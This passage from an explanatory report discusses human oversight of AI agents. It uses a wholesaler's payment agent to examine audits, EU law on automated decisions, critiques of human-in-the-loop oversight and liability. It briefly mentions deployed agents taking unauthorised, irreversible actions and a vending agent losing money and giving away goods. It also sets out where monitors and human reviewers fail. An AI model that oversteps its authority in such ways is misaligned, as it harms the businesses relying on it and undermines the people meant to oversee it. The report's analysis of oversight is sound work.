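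Planted tests cover only the frauds somebody has thought of, and an auditor's forgeries may be cruder than a criminal's. Random samples can turn up a problem nobody expected if it is fairly common. Neither method is likely to find a harm that is very rare and unforeseen, but a daily limit on total payments would at least contain it.

### Changing the system

Suppose the next audit of 3,000 payments finds two cases where the agent paid twice for the same delivery because the supplier had split the order between two invoices. The best estimate is then about 27 such cases a month, with a 95% upper limit of about 84. Recovering the two overpayments would not fix the cause.

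The auditor can report this, but someone else needs the authority and budget to fix it. The sensible first step is to stop the agent from paying split orders, so the repair doesn't have to be rushed. After changing the matching rule, the head of IT should plant some new split invoices and repeat the old tests, in case the repair has broken something else. The same tests are needed when the agent or the monitor gets a new version of its underlying model, even if nobody at the wholesaler asked for the update.

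A fix that works in one place may not work in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending machine business and lost money. An improved version, with a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Similarly, if the wholesaler starts buying from suppliers in another country, its earlier audits will be weak evidence about the new payments.

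### What EU law requires

European Union law has three main provisions on human oversight of automated decisions. Two require human involvement in certain individual decisions, while the third mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The high-risk category includes some safety components and systems for uses such as education and the administration of justice. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority.

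None of this requires a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness does not always prevent errors, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their automated aid made mistakes and still followed its wrong instructions. A stricter law could require evidence that overseers catch errors at a stated rate.

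These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which include Article 14.

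Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

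An organisation might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities do not allow this, and require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The main court ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had given a woman a poor score before a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the prohibition by pointing to a later human decision that mostly follows the score.

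The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the European Commission's proposed reform of Article 22 would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article remains in force until the two sides agree on a new law.

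Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints about moderation, such as an appeal against a suspended account. Online platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small platforms are exempt. A platform can still suspend an account automatically, but a person must have some part in deciding the appeal. The article doesn't specify how large a part, so a platform could argue that a few seconds of a moderator's time is enough.

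A big company can give each complaint a proper look. About 365 people, each working six productive hours every day, could have spent two minutes on each of the 11.9 million EU complaints about account closures that Instagram received in the first half of 2025.

None of the three provisions would normally cover the wholesaler's payment agent. The wholesaler isn't an online platform, and paying a company's invoice isn't a significant decision about an individual. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. They also argue that the Act's oversight rules fit agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. The three provisions therefore offer little help to a company that wants to know whether its payment agent is safe.

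### Three criticisms of human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. People are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check reassures the public without fixing the algorithm.

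The evidence on automation bias and permission prompts supports Green's first point, though it doesn't show that oversight always fails. A payments clerk who phones the supplier has independent evidence, unlike an official who sees only a risk score. Green's second point is harder to answer. If the wholesaler tells its bank that "a person reviews all suspicious payments", that may be true even on a day when the clerk reads nothing properly.

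Green would first require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. A private company has no equivalent public approval step, but its board could still demand the evidence. For the payment agent, that evidence might come from a test in which reviewers check planted invoices at a normal workload, before the agent handles any real money.

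Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), criticise the habit of adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It is a trap because the person and the machine affect each other. For example, a clerk who would spot a strange invoice when working alone may approve it when a monitor has marked it as low risk.

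Crootof and colleagues also point out that laws often require a person in the loop without specifying what the person is there to do. The wholesaler's clerk might be there to catch fraud, to keep payments going when the agent breaks down, to give suppliers someone to talk to, or simply to slow things down. Catching fraud takes time and evidence, while keeping payments going takes regular practice at paying invoices by hand, because the skill fades without use. Slowing a payment might help even if the clerk isn't paying attention, because the real supplier may call in the meantime. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines. This is good advice for companies too, because they can't test whether a clerk is doing the job until they have defined it.

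In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. The pilots made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly from automation that normally did most of the flying. Elish argues that public accounts of such accidents tend to focus on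 the last person who could have acted and pay too little attention to the design that made the error likely.

The wholesaler's clerk could easily end up in that position. Suppose the clerk releases a fraudulent $50,000 payment on a day with 48 alerts, from a screen that doesn't show that the bank account is new. The log contains the clerk's name and the time of the click, but probably not the finance director's decision against hiring a second clerk.

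### Who should answer for the harm

One reply to Elish is that responsibility should rest with the people who set the limits and can stop the system. At the wholesaler, that means mainly the finance director, who chose the threshold and the staffing and can switch the agent off. Holding the director responsible gives someone who can improve matters a reason to do so. Jarmak similarly says that organisations should assign responsibility only where control exists.

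The clerk shouldn't escape responsibility altogether. If the alert showed the new account clearly, the workload was reasonable and the clerk skipped the phone call anyway, the clerk had real control and misused it. Responsibility should depend on whether a competent person with the same screen and the same amount of time would have caught the fraud. Planted tests can help to establish this. If clerks usually miss similar invoices under those conditions, whoever set the conditions is mostly at fault.

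A harder problem is that several organisations may each control part of the system. The wholesaler's agent may have begun paying split orders twice because the supplier of its model changed something without warning. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what model developers, system builders and users know about one another's work. The finance director can stop the agent, but may not know there is a reason to. A contract could partly address this by requiring the supplier to announce changes and pay for losses caused by any it did not announce.

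People can also have formal power without real control. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the required certificate, but the firm had no working limit on its router. Directors may not even know that their staff are using agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that such unapproved use is widespread, and argue that ignorance is a poor defence because directors have a duty to keep themselves informed. They argue that surprise at an agent's behaviour is a poor defence too. Deployed agents have already taken unauthorised, irreversible actions, so a company can foresee that kind of harm even if it can't predict exactly what its own agent will do.

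Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for what automated systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, a US court let a claim proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using the software. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a supplier may share responsibility with its customers. Blycha and colleagues also point to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

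Lawmakers could go further and impose strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm done by its agent even if nobody was careless. The victim wouldn't have to work out which of hundreds of steps went wrong or which employee should have noticed. Blycha and colleagues warn that without better ways to manage and insure the risk, strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all. Their proposed registry for agents is meant to ease this problem, which gives them a reason to stress it. But some discouragement may be appropriate if an agent costs other people more than it saves its owner.

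Liability also affects the threshold. If the wholesaler can pass 90% of a $50,000 loss on to a supplier, a miss costs it only $5,000, and the formula gives a threshold ten times as high. The wholesaler would then release payments it would have held if it bore the whole loss. Making the company liable for the full amount gives the finance director a reason to use $50,000 in the formula, while disciplining the clerk does not change the threshold.
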